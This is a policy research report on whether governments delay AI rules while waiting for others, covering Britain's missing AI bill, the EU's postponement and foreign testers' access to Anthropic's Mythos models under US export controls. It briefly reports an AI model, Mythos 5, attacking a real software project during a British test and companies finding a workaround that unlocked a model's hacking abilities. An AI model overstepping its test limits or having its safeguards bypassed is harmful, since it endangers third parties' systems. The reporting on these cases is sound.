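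This comparison exaggerates the problem in two ways. Epoch AI counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one too small to be statistically meaningful, and it notes that several leads would be moderately longer under a stricter test. More importantly, companies keep using a model after it loses the lead, so a late fix still protects their customers. The pace of releases is a much stronger argument against approving fixes model by model than against a slow rule on how developers must test or filter all their models.

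Delay can also mean that a dangerous ability reaches open-weight models before a regulator decides what to do about it. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Suppose a dangerous ability appears first in a centrally served model. If five bodies all start at once, they finish, on average, at about the time open-weight models catch up. If they act in turn, the last one decides about six months later, when a filter on the original service no longer keeps the ability out of reach. The four-month lag is for general capability, and a particular dangerous ability may spread faster or slower.

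The time available may also shrink while the procedures stay the same. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause in frontier AI development agreed between the United States and China, in which each country must be able to respond if the other secretly resumes. The time to respond is the time the cheater needs to catch up, minus the delay in putting a response into effect. In the paper's illustrative numbers, computing power keeps growing during the pause, and the trailing country's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.7 within two years. The paper is about rival states, not safety regulators, but the same subtraction applies to both. A chain of regulators that takes ten months would finish two months before a 12-month window closes, but two years later it would finish more than four months too late.

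## Have governments held back AI laws because of the United States or the EU?

Britain promised in July 2024 to regulate the most powerful AI models, and by December 2026 it still had no AI bill. In February 2025 three unnamed Labour sources told the Guardian that ministers were holding the bill back to align with the Trump administration. Ministers and their departments have given at least four other reasons for the delay.

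### Britain's missing bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which set out the new government's planned laws, the party promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" (Jones 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). Observers had expected a full bill, but according to GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer*, the government pulled it from the speech at the last minute and gave no reason.

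The bill's main purpose was to make voluntary promises binding. In November 2023, nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had agreed to let governments test their frontier models before release. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the bill would have required them to keep that promise. PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* also quotes a commitment by Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, to legislate to make the companies release their safety data. The government had therefore accepted the need for the measure and only had to put it into force.

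The UK government was supposed to have a draft ready by the end of 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*, an opinion article by a parliamentarian with his own AI bill. In November, the month Donald Trump won the US presidential election, Kyle said he would bring in the law within the next year, but no draft appeared.

The Guardian's sources said in February 2025 that ministers no longer planned to publish the bill before the summer. Other events that month fitted their account. Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, where Vice President JD Vance attacked "excessive regulation", and it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons technology committee, said her committee had asked the science minister whether the bill had not appeared because Vance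 and Elon Musk had criticised Europe's approach. The technology department told the Guardian that it still intended to legislate, was refining its proposals to encourage innovation and investment, and would hold a public consultation in due course.

The Guardian reported that by June ministers wanted a larger bill covering both AI safety and copyright, which would not be ready before the next King's Speech. The government was then fighting the House of Lords over AI companies' use of copyrighted work. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes how that dispute dominated the final stages of a separate data bill. Adding copyright to the AI bill brought musicians, publishers and their lawyers into an argument that had previously concerned a few AI developers.

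Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025, and the commitment weakened. On 17 November a minister told the Lords that the government could not confirm the timing of any AI bill, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). On 3 December, according to *UK govt more focused on specific legislation than an AI bill* (Hersey, 2025), Kendall told MPs that she did not expect a general AI bill in the next session and would concentrate on specific problems such as protecting children online. In a later written answer, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the government gave a reason of principle, which was that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use.

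The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill. Lewis Silkin's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) notes that the closest measure was a power to let businesses test new products, including AI, under controlled conditions. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July and abolished the technology department that had been responsible for the bill, as described in Tech Policy Press' *Burnham's first week redraws the map of UK tech governance*.

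His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then offered a new explanation. He said Britain had too little energy and too few data centres to build superintelligence, and its copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer interviewed for *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), thought the minister was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed work risks a civil claim from the owners but is unlikely to be committing a crime. The bigger problem with Narayan's argument is that the promised bill was aimed at models that companies build abroad and sell in Britain, and a shortage of British data centres does not make those safer.

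### How much of the delay did Washington cause?

The claim that ministers held back AI laws because of the United States rests on three sources the Guardian did not name. They may well have known what ministers were thinking, but they may also have all heard the same rumour, or wanted to embarrass a leadership they thought too friendly to Trump. Only Onwurah's question is on the record.

The timing partly supports them. The bill first slipped in July 2024, when the Biden administration was leading much of the international work on AI safety. Trump's election didn't immediately change the British position, since Kyle was still promising a law that November. But the further delay in the first half of 2025 followed a change in American policy. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes a February 2025 executive order that planned tariffs and other countermeasures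 against foreign rules that harm American companies. A British minister could reasonably have concluded that the bill might hurt the country in trade talks. Kraus calls Trump's influence a major cause of the wider retreat from AI safety, but not the only one.

Domestic events could also have slowed the bill. Ministers widened its scope during a copyright dispute, the minister in charge changed, and then the department ceased to exist. The consultation promised in early 2025 had not taken place a year later. The delay could mean the government was afraid of annoying Washington, but it could equally mean that officials had never settled what the bill should contain.

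Britain's actions in October 2026 count against the explanation that governments have held back AI laws because of the United States. In September, Trump had dismissed the need for AI guardrails, and the White House had asked American developers to withhold new models from British testers. The testers had resumed work on such models by 12 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, so Britain could have lost that access again. Even so, the British government tabled an AI amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and stop them recurring, with the details left to later regulations. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*,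 reads it far more broadly. She says it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. By her reading, a developer could be covered just because a British energy company used its model.

Smith opposes the clause. If she is right about its scope, a government that had held back its AI bill mainly to please Washington would probably not have proposed it. If the narrower reading is correct, the clause is weaker evidence against that motive. A week earlier, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had complained that the government's latest AI announcement contained no new regulatory power, timetable or duty on developers, as ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain still had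 no legislative framework for frontier AI. It listed ten gaps, including the lack of any power to halt a model's deployment or to make developers report incidents.

On the fear of losing products, Smith also cites researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, who found that developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the EU. Britain had no general AI law during this period, while ministers hesitated to pass one, so its 7 percent must have other causes, such as data protection rules or commercial choices. The EU's AI Act might explain part of the four-point difference, but the EU differs from Britain in other ways too.

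Britain does not appear to have been waiting for Brussels either. If it had wanted the EU to go first, it could have acted when the duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, or when enforcement began a year later, but it produced no bill after either date. American policy offered no comparable date. The Guardian's sources described a government avoiding a quarrel with the United States, and a delay for that reason lasts until American policy changes.

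Britain may now be starting to wait for an international agreement instead. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the minister promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but also argued that no single country could deal with these problems alone. Burnham wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at a summit in November 2027, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026). At the start of December he was offering principles such as human control and independent verification, and *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026) objects that principles are not laws. Burnham has not said that British legislation must wait for the compact. If it does wait, it will arrive at least 40 months after the original promise, and its timing will depend on other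 governments, including Trump's. The Commons committee wants domestic law and an international convention together, which would avoid this wait.

### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The EU had already passed its law and had to decide whether to apply it on time. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment, and in August 2027 for AI built into products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The final version postponed the first date by 16 months and the second by 12.

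Of the reasons in the law's recitals, the lack of technical standards matters most here. A company that follows such standards can presume it complies with the Act. Without them, each company has to work out for itself what counts as, for example, adequate human oversight of a recruitment system. Europe's standards bodies were due to finish the standards in April 2025 but missed the deadline.

Kraus reports that the Trump administration also lobbied against putting the Act into effect. In 2025, Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, was already expecting a pause, which he attributed to both pressure led by the United States and the Commission's failure to produce guidance on time. Duball (2025), in *Navigate 2025*, quotes him as saying that companies "need to know what it is they have to adhere to". In July 2025 a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause. Four months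 later, shortly before the Commission reversed itself, the Financial Times quoted a senior EU official as saying that Brussels had been discussing changes to the Act with the Trump administration.

The strongest evidence that the United States did not cause the EU's delay is which duties the EU postponed. The rules for general-purpose models fall mainly on American developers, and the accompanying code of practice also missed its deadline, which was 2 May 2025. If the EU had mainly wanted to please the United States, postponing these rules would have made the most sense, but it applied them on schedule in August 2025. The duties it did postpone also bind thousands of European manufacturers, banks and employers, and European companies including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral had publicly asked for a two-year pause.

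However, late standards did not force the EU to wait so long. The Act allows the Commission to write its own technical specifications when the standards bodies fail to deliver, and the Commission could have tried that first. American pressure may have made a long postponement more attractive than a short one, but the missing standards explain far more of what happened.

The Commission also dropped its proposed AI liability directive, which would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI, but American influence had less to do with this than the timing suggests. The withdrawal came in February 2025, in the same week as Vance's speech in Paris. The Commission said governments were unlikely to agree on the directive. France had questioned it well before Trump's election, according to Kraus. In late 2023, France had also joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose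 models. At the time, a former French digital minister who had co-founded Mistral was warning that the AI Act could kill the company.

### What Canada, Australia, Switzerland and South Korea said

Canada's AI bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, had been before Parliament since June 2022. It lapsed in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and ended the parliamentary session. Foreign regulators played no part in that, but the positions of other countries appear to have influenced the later decision not to revive the bill. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister that May, said in June that the country had put too much weight on warnings and regulation. He also told reporters that regulating was hard when neither the United States nor China wanted any constraint.

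Solomon's remark is closer to an official admission of waiting than anything a British minister has said. But he also made an economic argument that would have applied regardless of what the United States did, and he did not say Canada would legislate once the United States had.

Australia's government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in September 2024, and pointed to similar plans in the EU and Canada to support acting. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, its economic advisory body, recommended pausing the guardrails until reviews had found where existing law fell short. The government dropped them in its national AI plan of December 2025 and relied instead on existing laws, with a new safety institute to advise. Its stated reason was that those laws already applied to AI, and it didn't cite a foreign regulator. But American policy had by then made the guardrails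 less attractive, and a government that wanted to avoid a dispute might have given the same explanation.

The Swiss government did name a foreign law before deciding how to regulate AI. In November 2023, before either text was final, it ordered a study of ways to regulate AI that would be compatible with the EU's AI Act and with an AI treaty that the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, was drafting. The study was due by the end of 2024. In February 2025, six months after the Act entered into force, ministers chose to ratify the treaty and amend Swiss laws sector by sector rather than copy the Act.

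In that sequence, the Swiss seem to have been waiting for information. Much of Swiss industry sells into the EU, so officials had good reason to read the final text before choosing. They also set themselves a deadline, which avoided the open-ended wait that countries following another's lead can face. But ministers never said they would hold back a finished Swiss law until the EU acted, and the country's legislative process is slow anyway. In February 2025, ministers gave officials until the end of 2026 to prepare a draft for consultation.

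South Korea went ahead with its law but delayed the penalties. Its parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, after Trump's election, and the law took effect in January 2026. The fines are small, at most 30 million won (about $20,000), and the science ministry gave companies a grace period of at least a year before it would impose them. The ministry said companies needed time to prepare. It announced this plan in September 2025, two months before the European Commission proposed postponing the EU's duties, so it cannot have been copying that proposal. Fear of American trade measures might have encouraged leniency, but the ministry didn't give it as a reason.

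### Governments that went first

South Korea also moved early, as its law came into force 22 months before the EU's main high-risk duties are due. Kraus quotes commentators who found the law far friendlier to innovation than the EU's Act, which suggests that Korean legislators used the European text as a comparison without needing to see how it worked in practice.

Italy, an EU member state, has moved ahead of the EU. A decree that took effect on 30 September 2026 introduced criminal penalties for failing to adopt required safeguards or human oversight for high-risk AI, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The EU's own duties for high-risk AI start 14 months later. Italy still depends on the EU to define which AI is high-risk, because its AI law takes its definitions from the EU's Act.

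China regulated recommendation algorithms in March 2022, synthetic images and audio in January 2023, and public generative AI services that August, a year before the EU's AI Act entered into force. China's example is less informative about smaller countries, because the leading American developers don't offer their models in mainland China, so the government didn't risk losing access to them by acting first. Many of its requirements also concerned political control of content, which other governments had not agreed was needed.

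American states have passed AI laws despite opposition from many people in Washington. In 2025 Congress considered banning most state AI laws without passing a federal law to replace them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. Kraus counts 18 new California laws, along with a general AI law in Texas and rules for mental health chatbots in Utah. Some state politicians did change their minds because of federal hostility. Jared Polis, the Colorado governor who signed one of the major state AI laws in 2024, came to support a federal moratorium. California has an advantage over foreign governments because most leading American developers have their headquarters there and would find it costly to leave.

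Records of when ministers dropped or postponed a draft, and what they said at the time, are better evidence of how much governments wait for one another than counts of laws, which cannot settle the question. Few countries have a general AI law, and those laws differ so much in content that a statistical comparison would reveal little. US states offer a larger sample, but they share a federal government, a press and many of the same lobbyists, so several may act together without learning from each other. Volden and colleagues' warning against reading too much into patterns of adoption applies here too.

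The table shows a grade for each case based on that evidence. A case counts as "stated waiting" only if an official said publicly that the country was holding back until a foreign authority acted, and no case meets that standard.

| Case | Grade | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| UK: no bill in the July 2024 King's Speech | Another cause | Ministers pulled it during Biden's presidency and gave no reason |
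| UK: further delay in early 2025 | Plausible waiting, on the US | Three unnamed Labour sources, and timing that fits; the department denied dropping the plan |
| UK: still no bill in December 2026 | Another cause, with some US influence possible | Copyright dispute, ministerial changes and an abolished department; ministers proposed AI powers despite US hostility |
| EU: high-risk duties postponed | Another cause, with some US influence likely | Missing standards; duties on mostly American developers began on time |
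| Canada: bill lapsed in January 2025 | Another cause | The parliamentary session ended |
| Canada: bill not revived | Plausible waiting, on the US and China | The AI minister named their reluctance as an obstacle |
| Australia: mandatory guardrails dropped | Another cause | The government said existing laws were enough |
| Switzerland: choice of approach deferred to 2025 | Plausible waiting, on the EU | The government asked in advance for options compatible with the AI Act |
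| South Korea: grace period on fines | Another cause | The ministry cited companies' need to prepare, and announced its plan before the EU proposed a delay |
| China, Italy and US states | No waiting | Each acted before the EU's high-risk duties or a US federal law |

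## Can a national body test a model before the developer's home government allows it?

A foreign body can test an American model before the US government approves it, but only while the developer is willing and the government doesn't object. Britain's AI Security Institute published tests of one such model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, and nothing public suggests that it needed US permission. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had no version of Mythos to test until about September. Between those dates, the US government barred foreigners from the newest version for 18 days. By the autumn, even the British institute didn't have access to the latest version.

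### Britain gets the model and the EU does not

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. It considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to sell openly, so it set up Project Glasswing, which gave access only to selected organisations so that they could repair their own systems first. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, the first members were 12 American technology companies and 40 other organisations that Anthropic didn't name.

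On 13 April, the British AI Security Institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level hacking exercises. No model could complete these exercises before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would beat a well-defended one. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that by 13 May the institute had tested a newer version, which completed the same attack in six of ten attempts.

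In April Politico also asked officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about their access to Mythos. Only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about the model, and it had not been able to test it. ENISA declined to comment. Gizmodo took the same survey to suggest that some agencies had received a limited preview of an unknown kind, so the contrast with Britain may have been slightly weaker than it looked.

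The Decoder attributes the contrast mainly to technical capacity. The British institute had more than 100 technical staff, could pay above standard government rates and had already tested at least 16 models. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 total staff, but rigid pay scales and slow hiring had left important posts empty. This helps explain why Anthropic went to the British first. It doesn't explain why OpenAI offered the European Commission a comparable model in May (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*), despite the same staff shortages.

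The EU may have been waiting partly on the US government even before any export order existed. The Star's *EU girds for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model* (2026) cites a person familiar with the plans who expected that any final decision on EU access would need American approval. In a CNBC report relayed by MEXC, a source said Anthropic had told EU officials to seek permission from the US government, which had no particular objection to the EU but was worried about sharing Mythos with foreign governments in general. Both reports rely on anonymous sources, who could be the same person, and Anthropic was under pressure from Brussels and had an obvious interest in blaming someone else for the delay.

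Anthropic told the Commission over the last weekend of May that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). ENISA could not start work at once because the EU first had to set up a secure way of using the model (Digital Watch, *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*). The two sides still had to agree on terms, according to a source cited in Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

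### The export order of 12 June

The US Commerce Department order that took Fable 5 offline in June barred all foreign nationals from both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the model ENISA later tested. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, and only Glasswing partners could use it.

Export controls normally restrict what a company may send abroad. American rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export. The June order covered foreigners in the United States too, including Anthropic's employees. The National Law Review calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

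Its analysis also shows why Anthropic could not simply block foreign accounts. Businesses connect AI models to their internal tools, coding systems and software agents, which pass on requests from whoever is using them. An American company with an American account might therefore send the model a question from an engineer in Bangalore, or from an Indian citizen in Texas. Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of the person behind each request, which is why Americans lost access to the models too.

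The two sides disagreed about whether the order was justified. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround in Fable 5 that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

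Other governments had little influence over the decision, even though it removed the models from their countries. The British institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and no tester had found a method that broadly defeated them. When Downing Street asked for a British exemption, the White House said there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web (2026).

The same article says that ENISA lost its access to Mythos, but the Commission said on 1 July that Anthropic's offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). The order therefore disrupted a negotiation rather than any ENISA tests. The talks did not stop altogether, as Leodex's *ENISA negotiates Mythos AI access amid US export controls* mentions a meeting on 18 June, in the middle of the ban.

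American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. On 26 June the US government approved it for a group of them that "operate and defend critical infrastructure", according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic says Mythos 5 gets approval for small set of select customers*. On the same day OpenAI said it would at first offer a preview of its new GPT-5.6 only to partners that the US government had approved (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI did this at the administration's request, so the government could influence who received a model without issuing a formal order.

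In exchange for the lifting of the controls on 30 June, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the US government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Four weeks earlier, the president's executive order had ruled out using its voluntary testing framework to make approval compulsory, but export controls gave the government another way to impose much the same requirement.

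### What delayed ENISA until September

Mythos 5 stayed largely closed to foreigners after the controls ended. On 30 June, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the US government on access for more domestic and international partners. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. This confirmation came 150 days after the British institute published its first results.

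| Period in 2026 | Days | Main obstacle to ENISA's access |
|---|---|---|
| 13 April to 31 May | 48 | Anthropic had made no offer, and may have wanted US approval first |
| 31 May to 12 June | 12 | The two sides had not agreed on secure access |
| 12 June to 30 June | 18 | US export controls |
| 30 June to 10 September | 72 | Talks over terms continued, and Anthropic was still coordinating foreign access with the US government |

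The export order was in force for only 18 of the 150 days. It probably delayed ENISA for longer than that, because foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained uncertain after the government eased the restrictions. But a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard also describes months of wrangling over what kind of access ENISA should have, and says the American restrictions complicated those talks. The public record doesn't show how much of the last 72 days was due to the restrictions and how much to the disagreement over access.

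ENISA did not choose to wait. The EU had been pressing for access since April, and no European official is on record as preferring to see American or British results first. Anthropic decided whether to offer access, and the US government could stop it from following through. The US ban was enough on its own to prevent access for the 18 days it lasted. The evidence that the US government was responsible for the rest of the delay is weaker, because it comes from anonymous sources and Anthropic's brief references to coordination.

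The 150-day figure also compares the end of testing on one model with the start of testing on another. The British institute had finished testing Mythos Preview by 13 April, whereas ENISA had only started on Mythos 5 by 10 September. The gap is shorter for Mythos 5 alone. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) confirms that the British institute was testing that model in July, so it had access roughly six to ten weeks before the Commission's announcement. Anthropic's statement of 30 June mentioned only American organisations as having regained Mythos 5, so the British institute must have obtained it through a separate arrangement or a later approval.

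OpenAI's models reached ENISA much faster. The agency had GPT-6 Astra by 10 September, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). OpenAI had begun releasing Astra only a week earlier. The US government was evidently not keeping every powerful American model from the EU. Either it was more worried about Mythos, or Anthropic was more cautious than OpenAI about sharing its models.

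It is hard to say how much the delay harmed Europe. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the European Parliament in May that companies were already finding and fixing flaws with less sophisticated models, and that Mythos did not mean doomsday for cybersecurity. Slow repairs may also matter more than slow discovery. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) reports an ENISA survey in which 45% of the companies that manage IT services for others took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. Even if ENISA had found a flaw in June, those companies' customers might still have been exposed in September.

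ENISA's official threat level for the two years to July 2026 does not account for AI because the agency is still assessing its effects. Earlier access to Mythos could have let ENISA finish that assessment sooner, although nobody at the agency has publicly said that lack of access delayed it.

### The British institute misses Mythos 5.1

In early September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations. According to Jones (2026), *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, this was the first time the company had released a model without submitting it to the institute beforehand. Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to bring in other domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. The Cabinet Office said only that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and other companies. ENISA didn't receive the new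 version either.

In September, the White House requested that new models be withheld from the institute until American testers had finished. This would explain the omission, though Anthropic's announcement did not mention such a request. The institute did test Astra that same week, so either the American policy did not yet cover all new models or OpenAI had submitted Astra before the policy applied.

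Relations between the institute and Anthropic did not break down. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that on 23 October both published reviews of a July incident in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a British test. Earlier in October, the British AI minister had said that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models. These may have included Mythos 5.1, but no public statement up to early December appears to confirm that the institute has it.

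The British experience weakens the argument that better testers would have solved the EU's problem. The institute's expertise and contacts got it access to Mythos Preview in April, but it did not get Mythos 5.1 in September, when it still had both. The difference was the American government's involvement. In its June post, Anthropic promised designated US government partners early access to important new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power to support the tests. It made no such commitment to any other government. Anthropic has much stronger reasons to satisfy the US government, which can switch off its products, than the British institute, which can only request access.

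### Did the EU fail to use its own powers?

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said in May that the EU would ensure it got access to Mythos, "if needed", once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August. So arguably the EU's own legal timetable delayed it first, and then its reluctance to use the powers it had.

For the first 111 of the 150 days, the AI Office could ask Anthropic for the model but could not compel the company to provide it. It could have tried to compel Anthropic in the remaining 39 days, from 2 August to 10 September. There is no public sign that it did, and Regnier credited the result to "constructive engagement". The prospect of enforcement may have made Anthropic more cooperative, but the company had made its offer two months before the AI Office's enforcement powers began.

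It was also debatable whether the EU's AI Act covered Mythos. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the Act, told Politico in April that the EU had no leverage because Anthropic had not put the model on the market. But the EU's guidelines count even a company's internal use of a model as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a service offered in the EU or affects the rights of people there.

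Caroli's point became less important once Fable 5 was on sale in Europe, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. From 2 August the AI Office had a reasonable argument for demanding access to that model. But the Office's powers are for checking whether a developer complies with the Act. ENISA wanted Mythos to protect European systems, and its access is limited to defensive use, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. An evaluation by the AI Office might have taught the EU a lot about the model without giving ENISA a tool for daily use.

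A second American export order would be a harder test of the EU's powers. Anthropic would have to either break US law or refuse a demand from the Commission, which could fine it. The Commission could also restrict the model in the EU, but that would achieve nothing if the company had already switched it off. The US government might exempt European testers to spare the company this choice, but Britain's failed request in June suggests that the EU should not rely on getting an exemption.

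The EU was also responsible for some of the delay. When Anthropic made its offer, seven weeks after announcing the model, the EU had no secure arrangement ready for using it. The Commission and ENISA are now drawing up a plan for access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. With that in place, the next offer should lead to tests sooner, provided the US government allows the company to make one.

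ENISA is also testing models that don't require American consent. In October it was testing how well models from the French developer Mistral find, fix and exploit software flaws, according to ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026). Webtekno's *AB Siber Ajansı'nın Çinli Yapay Zekâ Modellerini Gizlice Test Ettiği Ortaya Çıktı* reports that ENISA's director has confirmed tests of Chinese open-weight models. ENISA runs these open-weight models on its own offline computers and needs nobody's permission. But testing French and Chinese models is a poor substitute for testing closed American ones if the most dangerous abilities appear first in the American models, as they did with Mythos.

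## Who acted first when an AI product caused concern in several countries?

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, was the first European authority to restrict ChatGPT, in March 2023, and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, in January 2025. An authority can examine a public product itself and apply existing law, whereas testing an unreleased model requires the developer's cooperation, which is why the EU waited for Mythos. When people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images in January 2026, several governments outside the United States acted within days. The OpenAI agent incidents of summer 2026 were harder for any regulator to see.

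### Italy restricts ChatGPT

The Garante opened its case after press reports of a bug in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). Ten days later its president ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. He signed the order alone, under an emergency rule, and the other members ratified it on 8 April. OpenAI responded by blocking Italian users, according to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory.

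OpenAI offered a meeting on 3 April and held a video call with the Garante two days later. On 11 April the Garante set nine conditions in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (Garante Privacy, 2023). OpenAI had to meet seven of them by the end of the month, including explaining how it used personal data in training, letting people object, and asking users their age. The Garante promised in a press release, *ChatGPT* (Garante Privacy, 2023), that the service could return once OpenAI had complied. It returned on 28 April, 29 days after the original order.

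Italy's order required OpenAI to offer the tools for objecting and correcting errors "at least" to people connecting from Italy, and it required an age check only for users there. OpenAI could therefore have met much of the order without changing ChatGPT for anyone else.

Canada's federal privacy commissioner announced an investigation on 4 April, five days after the Italian order. Spain's authority asked the European Data Protection Board, where the EU's national authorities meet, to make ChatGPT a priority, and the European Audiovisual Observatory gives the Italian restrictions as background to that request. *European privacy watchdog creates ChatGPT task force* reports that Spain opened its own preliminary investigation on 13 April. The board set up a ChatGPT task force the same day. Its statement, which Malta's regulator, the IDPC, carried in *EDPB resolves dispute on transfers by Meta*,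 says members had discussed the Italian action. In July, the press reported that the US Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from OpenAI.

Italy evidently prompted the European response, but that doesn't mean the others had been waiting for it. Nobody has shown that Spain had a case ready and was holding it back. The other European authorities did not copy Italy's restriction. A source at one national watchdog told Reuters that member states hoped to align their policies after Italy's move, but said this would take time. The task force published its preliminary views on 23 May 2024, about 13 months after the board created it. Several national investigations were still open by then, according to William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*.

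### How Italy lost the case to Ireland

When a company handles personal data across several EU member states, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) normally gives the main role to the national authority in the country where the company has its main or only EU establishment. This lead authority is the company's single point of contact and makes the decision in cooperation with the authorities of the other countries concerned. Lawyers call this arrangement the one-stop shop. It doesn't apply to a company with no EU establishment, which each national authority can investigate and fine over the data of people on its own territory.

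OpenAI was in that position when Italy acted. The company says it created an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian order, but the Irish authority didn't formally recognise it as OpenAI's EU establishment until 15 February 2024. These dates come from the judgment in OpenAI's later challenge, Tribunale di Roma (2026).

The Garante had sent OpenAI formal charges on 26 January 2024, 20 days before that recognition. It continued the case, and on 2 November 2024 it fined the company €15 million and ordered a six-month public information campaign. It accused OpenAI of, among other things, failing to report the March 2023 data breach, training its models without first identifying a legal basis, and having no system to check users' ages.

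The Garante and OpenAI both accepted that Ireland had become the lead authority. The Garante sent Ireland its files on continuing breaches, but argued that it could still punish those completed before 15 February 2024. OpenAI replied that the whole case should have moved to Ireland.

The Court of Rome agreed with OpenAI on 18 March 2026 and annulled the decision. It relied mainly on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, under which a pending case passes to the new lead authority if a company gains an EU establishment before the first authority has made a final decision. The judge acknowledged that the opinion isn't binding legislation but treated it as authoritative guidance. The Garante pointed out that the Board had described the problem as concerning "mainly" continuing breaches, but the judge answered that "mainly" does not mean "only".

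She also had a practical objection to the Garante's distinction. A court would have to examine the merits, deciding whether each alleged breach had ended or was continuing, before it knew which authority had the right to bring the case. One company could also face different authorities over different parts of the same conduct. Other national authorities had already handed their ChatGPT files to Ireland.

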